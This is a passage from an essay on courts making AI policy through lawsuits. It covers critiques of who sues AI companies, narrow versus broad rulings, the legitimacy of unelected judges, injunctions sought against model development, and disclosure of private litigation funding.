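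She found too little variety in who was suing and where. Many plaintiffs were successful authors, artists or large companies, and most of the cases were in Northern California. This part of the critique is now the most outdated, since bereaved families, consumer groups and nine states have sued since then. But people with small, widely shared injuries are still rarely among the plaintiffs. In *Doe v. GitHub*, a judge dismissed privacy claims because the plaintiffs had not identified the sensitive information at issue.

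Solow-Niederman still sees a role for courts. Lawsuits give judges concrete facts, draw public attention to a problem and can force companies to disclose information, although companies sometimes avoid doing so. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a federal judge told OpenAI to name the members of its corporate entities to show that the case belonged in federal court. OpenAI returned to state court instead. Solow-Niederman mainly recommends more lawsuits by more kinds of people, and narrow holdings from the first courts to face a new technology.

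The law professor Eric Talley studied when one decision sets off a chain of imitations and concluded that the necessary conditions are implausible in most cases. That is a reason to worry less about early rulings, although *Zeran* shows that such chains do occur. Another law professor, Jeffrey Rachlinski, replied to Schauer that legislatures make characteristic errors of their own. Section 230 supports his point, because Congress wrote it partly in reaction to one trial judge's ruling about one bulletin board.

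More lawsuits will help only if enough of them end in opinions, and most settle. Following the advice to rule narrowly limits the damage from a wrong decision, but also the benefit of a right one. The court in the coworker's case ruled narrowly, and the dead patient's family got almost nothing from the ruling. Judges should be narrow about matters that change quickly, such as what a model can do or how well a company can monitor it. They can be broader when the reason for a rule has nothing to do with the technology. For example, a company that knows of a specific danger and can easily stop it should have to act, whether the danger comes from a chatbot or an agent.

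### Unelected judges and private funders

Solow-Niederman set aside the question of whether courts have the right to make AI policy. Critics of strategic litigation object that federal judges serve for life, hear only from the parties and a few outsiders, and answer to no voters. The donors and law firms who choose the cases are even less accountable. For example, a foundation that couldn't persuade Congress to slow AI development could pay for lawsuits until one judge agreed.

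This objection is weak against ordinary injury suits. Someone has to decide whether a dead teenager's parents can recover damages, and a judge who bars recovery also makes policy, by leaving the family to bear the loss. Most of these suits depend on state law, and in most states the judges of the highest court face elections of some kind. If voters dislike a negligence rule, their legislature can change it. Congress has also had chances to intervene, and the Senate's 99 to 1 vote suggests that it didn't want to shut the states out, though that vote was about statutes and doesn't show approval of court rulings.

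The objection is much stronger against constitutional rulings. If the Supreme Court held that nearly all model output is protected speech, no legislature could reverse it, even after a disaster. Judges should therefore be most cautious about the First Amendment claims that AI companies and free-speech groups bring, though critics of activist courts usually worry about safety groups and plaintiffs' lawyers.

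The case for leaving decisions to legislators is strong when plaintiffs seek a sweeping injunction. Four nonprofits want a single state judge to stop five companies from developing more advanced models. The order would affect national security, the economy and more than a billion users, almost none of whom would have a say. If the danger is as great as the nonprofits believe, the ordinary political process may be too slow. But a judge can't easily test that belief, whereas Congress can hold hearings, hire experts and apply the same limits to every developer. A judge who found an imminent danger could issue a narrower order, such as requiring outside supervision of one hazardous experiment, while legislators considered the rest.

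Private funding doesn't by itself make a lawsuit illegitimate. In *NAACP v. Button* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the NAACP's litigation was a form of political expression that Virginia could not suppress, and observed that a minority may have no other practical way to seek redress. AI companies pay for their own side of these cases, usually with far more money. A ban on outside funding would leave injured families to face them with whatever lawyers would work for a share of the damages. Disclosure is a better remedy. Courts could require each side to name anyone who pays for its case or can veto a settlement, since a funder who wants a precedent may push a client to refuse a good offer.
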